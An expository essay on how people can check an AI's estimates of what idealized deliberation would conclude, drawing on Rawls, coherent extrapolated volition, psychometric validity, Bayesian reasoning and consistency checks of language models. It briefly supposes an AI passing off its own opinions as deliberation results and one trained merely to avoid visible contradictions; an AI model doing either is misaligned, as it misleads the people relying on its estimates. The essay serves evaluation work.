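# Checking AI estimates of what idealized deliberation would conclude

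## What is the AI estimating, and why is there no answer to check it against?

Idealized deliberation is reasoning under conditions that no real group of people can meet. The deliberators might know every relevant fact, have unlimited time, or choose the rules of their society without knowing what place they will hold in it. Philosophers use such procedures to work out what justice requires or what a person has reason to want, because an opinion that people would abandon after more information and thought seems a poor guide. Some writers on artificial intelligence propose that a powerful AI act on what people would conclude if they deliberated under ideal conditions. People disagree about values and often misjudge their own, and a fixed list of values written into the AI would preserve the mistakes of whoever wrote it.

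Nobody can carry out an idealized deliberation, so the AI has to give an *estimate* of what it would conclude. Scoring that estimate would require the *ground truth*, the conclusion the deliberation would actually reach, which no one will observe. People who want to know whether an estimate is any good therefore have to rely on *checks*, which are tests that don't need the ground truth. They can look for contradictions among the AI's answers, reword the question to see whether the answer changes, or ask other AI models the same question. They can also use deliberative polls, in which a real sample of citizens studies and discusses an issue. Whether these checks measure validity (how far a measurement captures what it is meant to measure) as well as reliability (how far repeated measurements agree) depends first on what exactly the AI is estimating.

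### Three idealized procedures

The best-known procedure comes from the philosopher John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls imagines people who must agree on principles for their society's basic institutions, such as its constitution and its system of property. They choose behind a "veil of ignorance". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, they know the general findings of psychology, economics and biology, but not their own class, talents or idea of a good life, or their society's history or wealth. They choose from a list of the main conceptions of justice in the philosophical tradition. Rawls calls this situation the original position. He argues that the parties would settle on two principles. The first secures equal basic rights and liberties, and the second secures fair equality of opportunity and a guaranteed minimum of income and other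 resources.

Rawls idealizes impartiality by taking away the parties' knowledge of who they are. A moderator can ask a rich woman to set her wealth aside, but she can't forget that she is rich, devout or ambitious while keeping everything she has learned about how economies work. Rawls meant the parties' meeting only as a thought experiment, so his claim about what they would choose is itself an estimate, reached by argument.

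Rawls also held that the principles are fair because people in a fair situation would agree to them, an idea he called pure procedural justice. In a criminal trial, by contrast, the defendant either committed the crime or did not, and new evidence can show that the jury got it wrong. There is no separate fact about justice that could show that the people in the original position got it wrong.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that only actual agreements can bind people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls replied that the original position imposes no new obligations and helps people see what their existing convictions commit them to. Their dispute is about whether anyone should defer to the outcome, so an AI could correctly estimate what the parties in the original position would choose even if Dworkin was right that their choice binds nobody.

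Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligent machines, instead idealized people by adding to what they know and can do. His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) starts with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In a sense, Fred wants box B, since he would have picked it had he known. Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition and extends the idea to everyone alive. He proposes that the AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be and had matured together, so far as their wishes would then agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work, states the conditions more starkly, with people knowing everything the AI knew, thinking as fast as the AI and knowing themselves perfectly.

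No one can put the human population through idealized deliberation. Yudkowsky also thought that human social interaction was probably intractable to predict, and individual volition no easier. He therefore wanted the AI to keep track of three quantities. *Spread* is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are, *muddle* is how much they contradict one another, and *distance* is how hard they are to explain to the person as he is now. Distance matters most for checking. At short distance, Fred can confirm the estimate himself, because he agrees as soon as someone explains where the diamond is. At medium distance, he would need long education and argument first. At long distance, the present Fred finds his own extrapolated volition incomprehensible, so an observer learns very little from his assent or protest.

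Yudkowsky pointed out that calling a process "volition-extrapolating" doesn't make it so, since someone could give that name to a process that replaces Fred with a potted plant and reads the movements of its leaves. As a safeguard, he proposed that when spread and muddle grow too large, the AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess. This helps when the AI registers its own uncertainty, but much less when it computes a low spread and is wrong, because the spread is itself an estimate with no ground truth to check it against.

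Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), tried to state such a goal precisely. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, took his subject from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who uses "indirect normativity" for the strategy of specifying a process that would find the right values instead of specifying the values. The blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), which is critical of the proposal, summarises the construction. Take a mathematical model of one human brain. Specify an environment in which that brain spends centuries reflecting on the nature of the good. Then adopt whatever utility function it arrives at, a utility function being a rule that gives every possible state of the world a numerical score. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* has a compact version, which in slightly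 different words reads:

U(w) = the value I would assign to world w after idealized reflection.

Here the ideal conditions are time and resources, and the population is a single person. Nobody has a good enough model of a human brain, or a computer that could run one through centuries of thought. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares U to the number of primes below 2 to the power 2^100, which is easy to define and very hard to compute exactly. The comparison slightly understates the difficulty, because mathematicians can test a prime-counting formula on smaller numbers, where they know the answer, and have proved limits on how far off such formulas can be for large ones, while neither check is available for U. Christiano did not think the proposal was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. He claimed only that it was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that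 would not lead to obviously terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restriction.

### The parts of an estimate

The later discussion uses an invented example in which an AI reports that 70% of a country's adults would, after ideal deliberation, favour paying living kidney donors, who give up one of their two kidneys. The question is useful because it mixes disputed facts (whether payment would bring in more kidneys, and how donors fare years later) with a moral disagreement over whether payment exploits the poor. More information would presumably change people's views on the facts, but it is much harder to say how it would change their views on the moral question.

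Every estimate of this kind has four parts: a question, a population, a procedure and an outcome. The three proposals above fill them in very differently.

| | Question | Population | Procedure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rawls's original position | Which conception of justice should govern basic institutions? | Representatives of a society's adults | Choice without knowledge of one's own place, talents or aims | One agreement |
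| Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition | What should a very powerful AI do? | All living humans | More knowledge, faster thought, growing up farther together | The wishes that cohere |
| Christiano's formalization | How good is each possible world? | One person | A modelled brain reflects for centuries | A score for every world |
| Kidney example (invented) | Should living donors receive payment? | One country's adults | Full information, unlimited time, open discussion | A share: 70% |

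The question of whether to pay kidney donors needs to specify the kind of payment. A person might favour a fixed sum from the health service and detest an open market in kidneys, or the reverse. An estimate that doesn't specify which is meant could be right about one and wrong about the other.

The choice of population determines whose views count, and it can also determine whether a percentage makes sense. A long-standing objection to Rawls is that the original position contains no real agreement, only the rational choice of one representative person. If the veil of ignorance removes everything that distinguishes the parties, they have no basis for disagreeing, so the percentage can only be 0% or 100%. A figure of 70% therefore makes sense only if the procedure leaves people with some of their differences.

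Most of the difficulty is in the procedure, where small changes can reverse the outcome. In social contract theory, for example, Locke and Rawls both imagined free and equal people agreeing on a political order, but Locke's parties know their sex, wealth and religion. Locke assumed that most of them would accept a constitutional monarchy in which only men with enough property could vote. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls attributed this result to what the parties know, since the rich and powerful can use that knowledge to get better terms. He argued that parties without this knowledge would choose equal liberties.

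The same sensitivity shows up in the details of a simulated mind. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* gives the example of hunger. Hungry people reason worse and give less, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the model, but the capacity to go hungry may be part of what makes people care about the suffering of others. The programmer's decision is therefore a moral one, though it looks technical. *Legitimate Deliberation*, an essay that proposes trustworthy reasoning as an alternative target to coherent extrapolated volition, lists dozens of features that could make reasoning trustworthy and suggests that no simple theory captures them all. If so, somebody still has to make a long list of decisions about what "ideal" means in the kidney report.

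The outcome may be a verdict ("they would favour payment") or a distribution of views ("70% would favour it"). In the example, 70% is the share of adults the AI claims would end up in favour, not its confidence that the country would approve, and it could hold that claim with great confidence or hardly any. Getting from a distribution to a verdict takes a rule, so two AIs could agree on the share and still report opposite verdicts if they used different rules. Majority vote is the obvious rule, but Yudkowsky rejected it because a strong, settled preference among 10% of humanity might counter a slight and muddled one among 60%.

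### Three ways an answer can be missing

Many useful estimates have no ground truth when they are made. Suppose the AI also forecasts that the country's parliament will legalise payment within five years. People will be able to check that forecast within five years, and until then they can look at how the AI's earlier forecasts turned out.

Or suppose the AI states that 45% of the country's adults now favour kidney payments, without any deliberation. A survey would settle that to within a few points, and the answer is unknown only because nobody has paid for one. If the AI has produced a thousand such figures, a sceptic can commission polls on twenty of them, picked at random, and judge the rest by the results. A deliberative poll on kidney payments would cost a good deal more, but organisers could hold one, so an estimate of its result could be checked too.

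Unlike either of those, the 70% figure can't be checked by waiting or by spending more money. The same is true of every other estimate of what idealized deliberation would conclude, so the AI has no track record on such questions and the sceptic can't draw twenty cases to check. An excellent record on elections and opinion polls is evidence of skill at those tasks, but we would need a separate argument to show that the skill extends to idealized deliberation.

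"Never" may be too strong for Christiano's procedure, because a large enough computer could perhaps one day run a detailed model of a brain. If the definition takes the model's output as the answer, running the model would supply the ground truth. We could still doubt whether the model, after three hundred simulated years, thinks as the person would have, and no person has lived that long to provide a comparison. For Rawls's parties, more computing power does not seem able to remove the obstacle, since a being that does not know its own aims is no longer any particular citizen. In either case, an AI that acts on an estimate today has no answer to check it against.

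### When an estimate can be accurate

The 70% figure can be accurate or inaccurate only if there is something for it to match. All the later discussion of accuracy therefore assumes that the procedure is tight enough to have a definite outcome, or at least a definite range of outcomes. That assumption could fail. Deliberators who hear the case for payment first might end up somewhere different from those who hear the case against it first, even if everyone hears everything eventually. A reader commenting on *Legitimate Deliberation* argued that human preferences are loose enough for slightly different starting points to lead, after long reflection, to conflicting end states. A modest amount of variation does no harm. If every acceptable way of running the kidney deliberation would give a share between 60% and 80%, then 70% is accurate and 40% is wrong, though nobody can tell whether an AI's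 estimate falls in that range. If the acceptable ways would give shares from 10% to 95%, almost any figure fits, and the AI would do better to report the range. If nobody has said which ways are acceptable, the figure is neither right nor wrong, whatever checks are run.

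## What can any check show when the right answer is unknown?

Suppose the AI answers the kidney question in twenty separate conversations and reports 70% every time. The figure is highly reliable, but this consistency doesn't show that it is valid. The AI may have worked out how adults would divide after ideal deliberation, or it may be repeating how the people who wrote its training text divide now, which could also produce 70% every time.

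Psychologists have long had to deal with the difference between reliability and validity, since nobody can observe anxiety or intelligence directly. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, put the two on one scale, with reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible. Asking the same AI the same question again tests reliability. Asking a different AI is slightly closer to a test of validity, and comparing the AI's figure with the views of real citizens who have studied the issue is much closer.

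### Validity without a criterion

The easiest way to establish validity is to compare the measurement with a *criterion*, an independent result that people accept as the thing they care about. For example, an employer can give job applicants a block puzzle and compare their scores with how well they do the job a year later. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, call this criterion-oriented validation. It works for the AI's forecast about parliament and kidney payments but not for the 70% figure, which has no criterion.

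When the right answer is unknown, one approach is *construct validation*, which Cronbach and Meehl described. A construct is an attribute that researchers postulate to explain what they observe. In their invented example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. (Correlation runs from -1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.) A psychologist who only wants to predict sweating needs no more than that. If she claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, she has to use further results to rule out rival explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition. The scores also correlate with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense each student is (0.45) and with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt a student's thinking (0.55), but they have almost no relation to social class or career plans, a pattern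 that ambition would explain poorly.

Cronbach and Meehl called the whole set of expected relations a *nomological network*, and they required that some of the relations involve things people can observe. If the AI's kidney figure estimates the outcome of ideal deliberation, it should change when researchers establish a relevant fact, such as that donors have much worse health twenty years later, but not when the questioner merely swaps the order of two sentences. Most of the checks that people apply to such estimates test one of the relations in this network.

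A network helps only people who accept it. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can convince one that a test works and the other that it doesn't. Likewise, two people who disagree about whether ideal deliberators would keep their religious convictions expect different things of an accurate estimate, so they will interpret the same check of the 70% figure differently.

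Construct validation can occasionally produce a measure that people trust more than the evidence they started from. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of temperature, where the original evidence was that some objects feel hotter than others. Mercury columns tracked that feeling, and observers agreed on the readings. Samples of the same material also melted at nearly the same reading, and the kinetic theory of heat eventually explained why mercury expands. Today nobody would reject a thermometer because a bath feels warmer than it reads. AI estimates could conceivably progress in the same way, starting from the views of real citizens after discussion and eventually being trusted over those views. Reliability would be the easiest part to achieve, but the thermometer also had the support of the melting points and the theory, and it is hard to name any comparable regularities about deliberation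 that AI estimates have revealed.

Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow the 1955 advice, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

A measure should agree with other measures of the same thing. Campbell and Fiske added that it should also differ from measures of other things. Their example is a 1930s test of "social intelligence". Three of its parts, on memory for names and faces, sense of humour and recognising mental states, correlated at 0.23 to 0.31 with one another. On the whole, they correlated slightly more strongly with parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness, so there was no evidence that the social intelligence test measured anything separate.

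Someone could ask an AI, for each of a hundred policies, what it favours, what adults favour now, and what adults would favour after ideal deliberation. If its estimates for ideal deliberation match its own opinions almost perfectly, it is probably presenting those opinions as the result of deliberation. The two could also match because the AI's opinions are already well considered, but anyone who claims this needs a reason to believe it that doesn't rely on the estimates.

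### Confirming a model of something nobody can observe

Cronbach and Meehl concluded that a construct is "at best adopted, never demonstrated". Earth scientists have had a similar argument about computer models. Regulators wanted to know whether models of groundwater and rock chemistry could show that a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada would stay safe. Modellers began to call their models "verified" or "validated".

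Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz replied in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994) that nobody can verify such a model. Verifying a statement means demonstrating that it is true, which is possible only in a closed system such as a mathematical proof, where nothing outside the system can interfere. A groundwater model is open because it needs values for the properties of the rock everywhere, while geologists have measured them only in some places, and because it relies on many background assumptions.

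If the model's prediction matches what the geologists observe, it would still be a fallacy to conclude that the model is true. Oreskes and colleagues illustrate this with a promise to stay home and revise a paper if it rains. A visitor who finds the author at home can't infer that it's raining, because the author may have stayed in to work despite good weather. Several different models can also produce the same output, and two mistakes in a model can cancel out, so that it looks correct.

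An AI's estimate of what people would conclude could match the result of a short real discussion only because its mistakes cancel out, and still be wrong about idealized deliberation. Suppose an AI overestimates how fast people absorb facts about kidney donation and underestimates how far their views on the morality of payment will eventually shift. Over a few days of discussion the two mistakes could offset each other, and the AI's figure would match the participants' views. Given unlimited time, the participants would absorb all the facts anyway, and only the mistake about morality would be left. Oreskes and colleagues describe the same problem in groundwater models, where small errors that do no harm over the period with data grow large over much longer periods. They cite a review of five cases in which researchers later compared a model's forecasts with what had happened, and none of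 the five models had predicted the future accurately.

In their account, a match can still *confirm* a model, meaning make it more probable, and more numerous and varied matches give it more support. A mismatch shows that something is wrong, but often not what. Cronbach and Meehl made the same point about two tests that should correlate but don't. Either test could be at fault, or the researchers could be wrong about what both measure. If the kidney figure fails a check, the problem may be in the AI, the check, or the definition of ideal deliberation.

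One reply is that no science can meet the argument's standard. Oreskes and colleagues accept that nobody can verify any scientific hypothesis, so a lack of proof doesn't separate the kidney figure from well-established physics. Much of the dispute is also about words. Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, use "verification" for checking that a program solves its equations correctly. They think people can do this with a high degree of confidence, and that the main difficulty is validating the equations as a description of the world. Rykiel (1996) found ecologists calling validation essential in some papers and impossible in others, with Oreskes and colleagues on the "impossible" side.

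Many modellers call a model valid if it performs well enough for a particular purpose. That seems right for a flood model, because engineers can compare its forecasts with the river every spring. The definition helps less with a waste store that has to last for many centuries, and less still with the kidney figure, because nobody has a record of performance for those purposes. So I think the critics are right about the word "valid" here, but their opponents are right on the larger point that we should ask how much support an estimate has, and that a lack of proof is not decisive by itself.

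### Two limits that hold without the right answer

A mismatch can raise suspicion, and in two cases it also sets an upper limit on how accurate a set of estimates can be, even though nobody knows any of the right answers.

The first case comes from *classical test theory*, the standard statistical model of psychological tests. Suppose an AI estimates the outcome of ideal deliberation for 200 policies, and then does the whole job again from scratch. The theory treats each figure X as a stable part T, the average the AI would give over endless repetitions, plus a random error E:

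X = T + E

Reliability, written r, is the share of the variation in X that comes from T, and the correlation between the two runs is an estimate of it. Now let Y be anything at all that we might compare the figures with. Random error has no relation to Y, so whatever relation X has to Y comes through T, and the noise in X dilutes it:

correlation of X with Y = (correlation of T with Y) × √r

A correlation can't exceed 1, so the left side can't exceed √r. If r is 0.64, the AI's figures can't have a correlation above 0.8 with anything. The derivation doesn't use the values of Y, so Y can be the true outcomes of 200 idealized deliberations that will never take place.

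Such ceilings can matter in practice. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had language models grade texts repeatedly and found that a model's scores varied a lot from run to run, in the worst case almost arbitrarily. Averaging several runs raises the ceiling. If a single run has a reliability of 0.64, the average of four runs has a reliability of about 0.88 and a ceiling of about 0.94. But averaging only removes noise and does not change the correlation between T and Y. A perfectly reliable AI has a ceiling of 1 but may still have zero correlation with the truth. Correlation is also unaffected by constant errors, so an AI whose figures were all 20 points too high could still have a correlation of 1 with the truth.

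The other ceiling applies to accuracy directly. Two reports each state, for the same 100 policies, whether a majority would be in favour after ideal deliberation, and they contradict each other on 20. On each of those 20 at least one report is wrong, so they contain at least 20 errors between them. In general, if the reports give incompatible answers on a share d of the questions, and their error rates are e₁ and e₂, then

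e₁ + e₂ ≥ d

and their average accuracy is at most 1 - d/2. With 20% disagreement that is 90%. One report might be perfect and the other 80% accurate, or both might be 90% accurate, and the arithmetic can't tell us which. The same reasoning works for shares once we set a tolerance. If "accurate" means within 5 points of the truth, two figures more than 10 points apart can't both be accurate.

When the reports never disagree, d is zero and the ceiling is 100%. The floor is 0%, because both reports could be wrong about every policy. Some disagreement would lower the ceiling but also raise the floor. On a yes-or-no question with a definite answer, one of two contradictory answers must be right, so 20 contradictions guarantee 20 correct answers between the two reports, and an average accuracy of at least 10%.

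### Questions with more than one acceptable answer

This arithmetic assumes that incompatible answers can't both be right. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies a setting where that assumption often fails. Companies and researchers use language models in place of human raters to judge the output of other AI systems. To test such a judge, evaluators usually collect several human ratings for each item, reduce them to a single "gold" rating, and count how often the judge matches it. But a rater asked to call a sarcastic comment either toxic or harmless may find both answers reasonable, depending on what "toxic" covers. Guerdan and colleagues call this *rating indeterminacy*.

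When raters must choose one answer, a person and a model acting as a judge may accept the same two answers but pick different ones. The evaluator then records a disagreement that has nothing to do with the judge's quality. Guerdan and colleagues propose letting raters mark every rating they consider reasonable, which gives a "response set" for each item. They tested this on 11 rating tasks with 9 commercial language models. Judges selected using forced single ratings performed up to 31% worse than judges selected using response sets, though the typical gap may be much smaller.

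For idealized deliberation, the equivalent is to ask the AI for every result that an acceptable way of running the procedure could produce. One report might give 60% to 80% for kidney payments and another 70% to 85%. Those ranges overlap, so the two reports are compatible, whereas a range of 20% to 35% would conflict with both. Evaluators would need to penalise wide ranges, or an AI could avoid every conflict by answering "0% to 100%". Guerdan and colleagues could ask human raters to mark which answers they accepted, but nobody can ask the ideal deliberators. The range is therefore still an estimate, and like the single figure, it can't be checked against a known right answer.

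### How much a pass is worth

A pass can't prove that an estimate is accurate, but it can raise our confidence by an amount that depends partly on how often inaccurate estimates also pass. Suppose half of 1,000 estimates are accurate, and accurate estimates pass a check 95% of the time, so 475 of them pass. If inaccurate estimates pass 80% of the time, 400 of them pass too. Then 475 of the 875 passing estimates are accurate, so a pass should raise our confidence only from 50% to about 54%. If inaccurate estimates pass only 20% of the time, 100 of them pass. Then 475 of the 575 passing estimates are accurate, and our confidence should rise to about 83%.

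Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the general calculation:

odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of accurate estimates ÷ pass rate of inaccurate ones)

The multiplier is about 1.19 for the weak check and 4.75 for the strong one. For a failed check, the multiplier is calculated from failure rates instead of pass rates. The table uses even starting odds and the same 95% pass rate for accurate estimates.

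| Inaccurate estimates that pass | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 54% | 20% |
| 20% | 83% | 6% |

The middle row shows why a weak check can still be worth running. Passing it barely changes our confidence that an estimate is accurate, but failing it cuts that confidence from 50% to 20%, because accurate estimates rarely fail.

The hard part is finding out how often inaccurate estimates pass. For predictions of ordinary opinion polls, a researcher can collect a few hundred estimates that turned out wrong and count how many would have passed the check. No one can do this for idealized deliberation, so the rate has to come from other kinds of question, together with an argument that it carries over. The starting odds are also a matter of judgement. Someone might give a claim as narrow as "within 5 points of 70%" only a 10% chance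 at first, and passing even the strong check would raise that to only about 35%.

Training can also change the rate. Cronbach and Meehl recall the psychologist Harold Gulliksen's point that a test is still a good measure of ability if coaching improves pupils' schoolwork along with their scores, but a poor one if coaching improves only the scores. Similarly, training an AI until its answers pass a consistency check may improve its estimates, or may only teach it to avoid visible contradictions. In the second case, its inaccurate estimates will pass nearly as often as its accurate ones, and the top row of the table applies.

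### Why several passes don't simply add up

If the checks erred independently of one another, passing three as strong as the one in the bottom row would multiply the odds by 4.75 three times, raising even odds to about 99%. In the imaginary batch, 429 of the 500 accurate estimates would pass all three checks. Of the inaccurate ones, 100 would pass the first check, 20 of those would pass the second, and 4 of those would pass the third.

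That calculation assumes that an inaccurate estimate that has passed one check is no more likely than other inaccurate estimates to pass the next. Suppose instead that 100 of the 500 inaccurate estimates have a fault that none of the checks can detect, while the other 400 fail every check. Each check alone looks as strong as before, since 20% of inaccurate estimates pass it, but the same 100 pass all three. After three checks, 429 accurate and 100 inaccurate estimates remain, so our confidence should be 81%. That is slightly lower than after one check, because the second and third checks removed some accurate estimates and no more inaccurate ones. To combine checks properly, we would need to know how often inaccurate estimates that pass the first check also pass the second.

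Campbell and Fiske show how strong this effect can be with data that Kelley and Krey published in 1934. Schoolchildren rated one another on several traits, and their ratings for courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74. The courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with courtesy scores from a word-association test. Two different traits measured the same way therefore agreed far better than one trait measured in two ways. Someone who saw only the classmates' ratings might have taken the 0.74 correlation as evidence about the children, when much of it probably came from the method.

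Most checks on an AI's estimates compare answers from language models with other answers from language models. These comparisons can't reveal a *shared error*, a mistake that several answers or models make together. Suppose the models' training text contains little by people poor enough to find payment for a kidney tempting, and the models therefore misjudge how such people would reason. An AI could then give the same wrong figure however we worded the question, without contradicting itself, and other models trained on similar text could agree with it. A deliberative poll that included enough poor participants might expose the error, so passing that test is stronger evidence than passing another check that uses only the models' answers. The poll could still miss a mistake about how unlimited time would change people's views.

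## Does internal consistency show that an estimate is accurate?

The simplest way to check an AI's estimates is to compare them with one another. Suppose the AI estimates that 70% of adults would favour paying kidney donors after ideal deliberation but, when asked separately, that 60% of women and 65% of men would. If we treat every adult as a man or a woman, the overall share must be between 60% and 65%, so the three estimates can't all be right. We can see this without knowing how the deliberation would end.

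### Rules that connect the right answers

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this kind of reasoning into a general method. It needs a relation P between questions and a relation Q between answers, such that whenever the questions stand in relation P, their true answers must stand in relation Q:

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(y₁, y₂, …)

The x's are questions and the y's are their true answers, which may be unknown. If a model's answers break Q, at least one of them is wrong. In the kidney example, the questions concern a whole population and the two groups that make it up, so the overall share must be the average of the two group shares, weighted by group size.

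Fluri and colleagues first tried the method on chess, where programs play far better than people and no person can say exactly how good a difficult position is. The program Leela Chess Zero rates each position from -1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing about the game, so the rating should stay the same. In 200,000 such positions, Leela's ratings differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. So a superhuman program makes a few large mistakes that a beginner can recognise. An algorithm that searched for contradictions found up to nine times as many large ones as random sampling did, so passing a check on randomly chosen questions is weaker evidence than passing a search designed to find contradictions.

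Language models contradicted themselves much more often. When Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the probability that an event would happen and, separately, that it wouldn't, the two figures added up to less than 80% or more than 120% in 10.9% of pairs. In another test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, and then decided again with their criminal records altered. In 78 cases it refused bail to the original suspect but granted it when the record was worse. Those pairs of decisions are inconsistent, whatever the right decision was for each suspect. Companies have since replaced both models, so the failure rates are of historical interest, but the method doesn't depend on them.

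### Rules for shares of deliberators

An estimate such as 70% describes the share of people who would hold a view, so the AI's figures have to be consistent with one another, as real head counts are. The table gives four rules and, for each, invented figures that break it.

| Rule | What it requires | Figures that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The shares who do and don't favour a policy total 100% | 70% favour payment and 40% don't |
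| Conjunction | The share accepting both A and B is no more than the smaller share, and no less than the two shares added together minus 100% | 70% favour payment, 80% favour banning private buyers, and 40% favour both |
| Conditionals | The share accepting A, times the share of those people who accept B, equals the share accepting both | 80% think payment isn't exploitative, 90% of them favour it, and 60% hold both views |
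| Subgroups | The overall share is the weighted average of the group shares | 70% overall, 60% of women and 65% of men |

Wording matters even for negation. Some deliberators might be undecided, so "opposes payment" is not the negation of "favours payment". Having 70% in favour with 20% against is therefore consistent.

A contradiction also puts a lower limit on the size of the error. The 70% figure is at least 5 points above any possible average of 60% and 65%, so at least one of the three figures must be off by 2.5 points or more. The contradiction doesn't show which one, and the 70% might be exactly right. If "accurate" means within 5 points, all three could be accurate. For example, in a country with equal numbers of women and men, the true shares might be 64% of women, 69% of men and 66.5% overall.

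Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions*, applied a version of the subgroup rule to language models that stand in for survey respondents. They had models rate how harmful various claims could be, answering as a man, as a woman and from a neutral point of view. They then calculated where the neutral rating fell:

q = (neutral − women) ÷ (men − women)

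A value of 0 means the neutral rating matches the women's, and 1 means it matches the men's. A value outside that range means the neutral rating is more extreme than both. Neumann and colleagues tested 64 combinations of model, prompt and topic, covering divisive subjects such as abortion and illegal immigration. Only 20% passed.

The test assumes that the model interprets "neutral" as an average of men's and women's views. Neumann and colleagues tried four wordings because there is no standard way to ask for this average. A model could still have interpreted some of them as asking for an impartial view, and an impartial judge might well rate a claim as more harmful than either the average man or the average woman does. Some of the failures may therefore come from the wording of the question. That seems less likely for the kidney figures, since a question about "all adults" is hard to misread.

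A model can also pass by ignoring the differences between groups. If an AI answers 70% for the whole population and for women, men, the young, the old and the poor, the group figures average exactly to the overall figure. Another of Neumann and colleagues' tests can catch this. It checks whether simulated men and women differ on abortion and agree on claims such as "A circle is round". None of the seven model versions met both expectations. GPT-4 rated abortion claims nearly the same when simulating a man as when simulating a woman, although women in the human sample were more concerned than men. But the test relies on knowing where men and women differ and agree, and nobody knows this about groups of ideal deliberators.

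### How a check can reject an accurate estimate

The method depends on the true answers obeying the rule. When those answers are verdicts rather than shares, they can break even a rule of plain logic.

Suppose three ideal deliberators agree on all the facts. They also agree that the country should pay donors if and only if two moral claims are both true: payment doesn't exploit the poor, and it is acceptable to put a price on part of the human body. But they disagree about those claims.

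| | Payment doesn't exploit the poor | A price is acceptable | Pay donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

All three people are consistent, but a majority accepts each moral claim and a majority rejects the policy that everyone agrees would follow from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that no procedure for combining people's judgments can always produce a consistent set of group judgments if it must also work for any group of consistent individuals, count everyone equally and treat every proposition the same way.

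An AI that predicted this majority perfectly would answer yes, yes and no. A check for logical contradictions would reject those answers but accept yes, yes and yes, which gets the majority's vote on the policy wrong. Having the deliberators vote only on the two moral claims and deriving the policy from the result would avoid the contradiction, but that would be a different procedure, and it would lead to payment instead.

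The rules for shares still hold. Two thirds of the deliberators accept each moral claim, so the conjunction rule requires the share accepting both to be between one third and two thirds, and it is exactly one third. The rules would hold for any number of deliberators, because they follow from counting people who are each consistent. A tester should therefore ask the AI for shares and apply the logical rules to those, even if somebody later wants a verdict.

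Shares can cause a smaller problem when the AI reports an average over several possibilities. Suppose it thinks two outcomes are equally likely. In one, 40% of deliberators accept claim A and 40% of those people accept claim B, so 16% accept both. In the other, both figures are 80%, so 64% accept both. The AI's average for the share who accept both is 40%, but its averages for the other two figures are 60% each, which multiply to 36%. These estimates are sensible and come from a consistent picture of the world, but they break the conditional rule by 4 points. Testers need to allow some tolerance or ask for figures for each possibility separately.

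### Would further reflection change the outcome?

If ideal deliberators have finished, another ten years of discussion should not change their views. An AI therefore seems to contradict itself if it estimates 70% support for payment after ideal deliberation, but 55% if the same people continued for ten more years.

Fluri and colleagues applied a similar rule to the chess engine Leela. Leela's rating is meant to be the expected result if both sides play their best moves, so playing the move Leela recommends should leave the rating almost unchanged. In 2.6% of 400,000 positions, the rating changed by more than 0.1. In one position from a master-level game, Black's estimated chance of winning fell from 68% to 0% after Black played the rook move Leela had recommended, because the move let White force checkmate.

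The rule is justified in chess because best play is part of what the rating means. In deliberation, it is justified only if the procedure continues until nothing more would change anybody's mind, which is a natural reading of "unlimited time". It fails for a procedure with a fixed end, such as Christiano's modelled brain, which reflects for some number of centuries. One more century might well change the brain's conclusion, so an AI that predicted different conclusions for the two periods could be right about both. The rule also fails if people's views would keep drifting forever, but then "the outcome of unlimited deliberation" doesn't refer to anything.

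We could also apply the idea to the AI's own thinking. If the AI thinks for another hour and moves from 70% to 64% because it noticed an argument it had missed, the change is not inconsistent. But if it expects more thought to lower its estimate, it should lower the estimate now. Its estimate today should equal the average of the estimates it might hold after learning more, weighted by how likely each one is.

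Suppose the AI says that 40% of ideal deliberators would favour payment if donors' health suffers in the long run, that 80% would if it doesn't, and that the two outcomes are equally likely. Its average estimate should then be 60%, and an estimate of 70% would be inconsistent. But the true share in this example is either 40% or 80%, so the consistent estimate is 20 points off either way. The AI would do better to report both figures and say that the answer depends on donors' long-term health.

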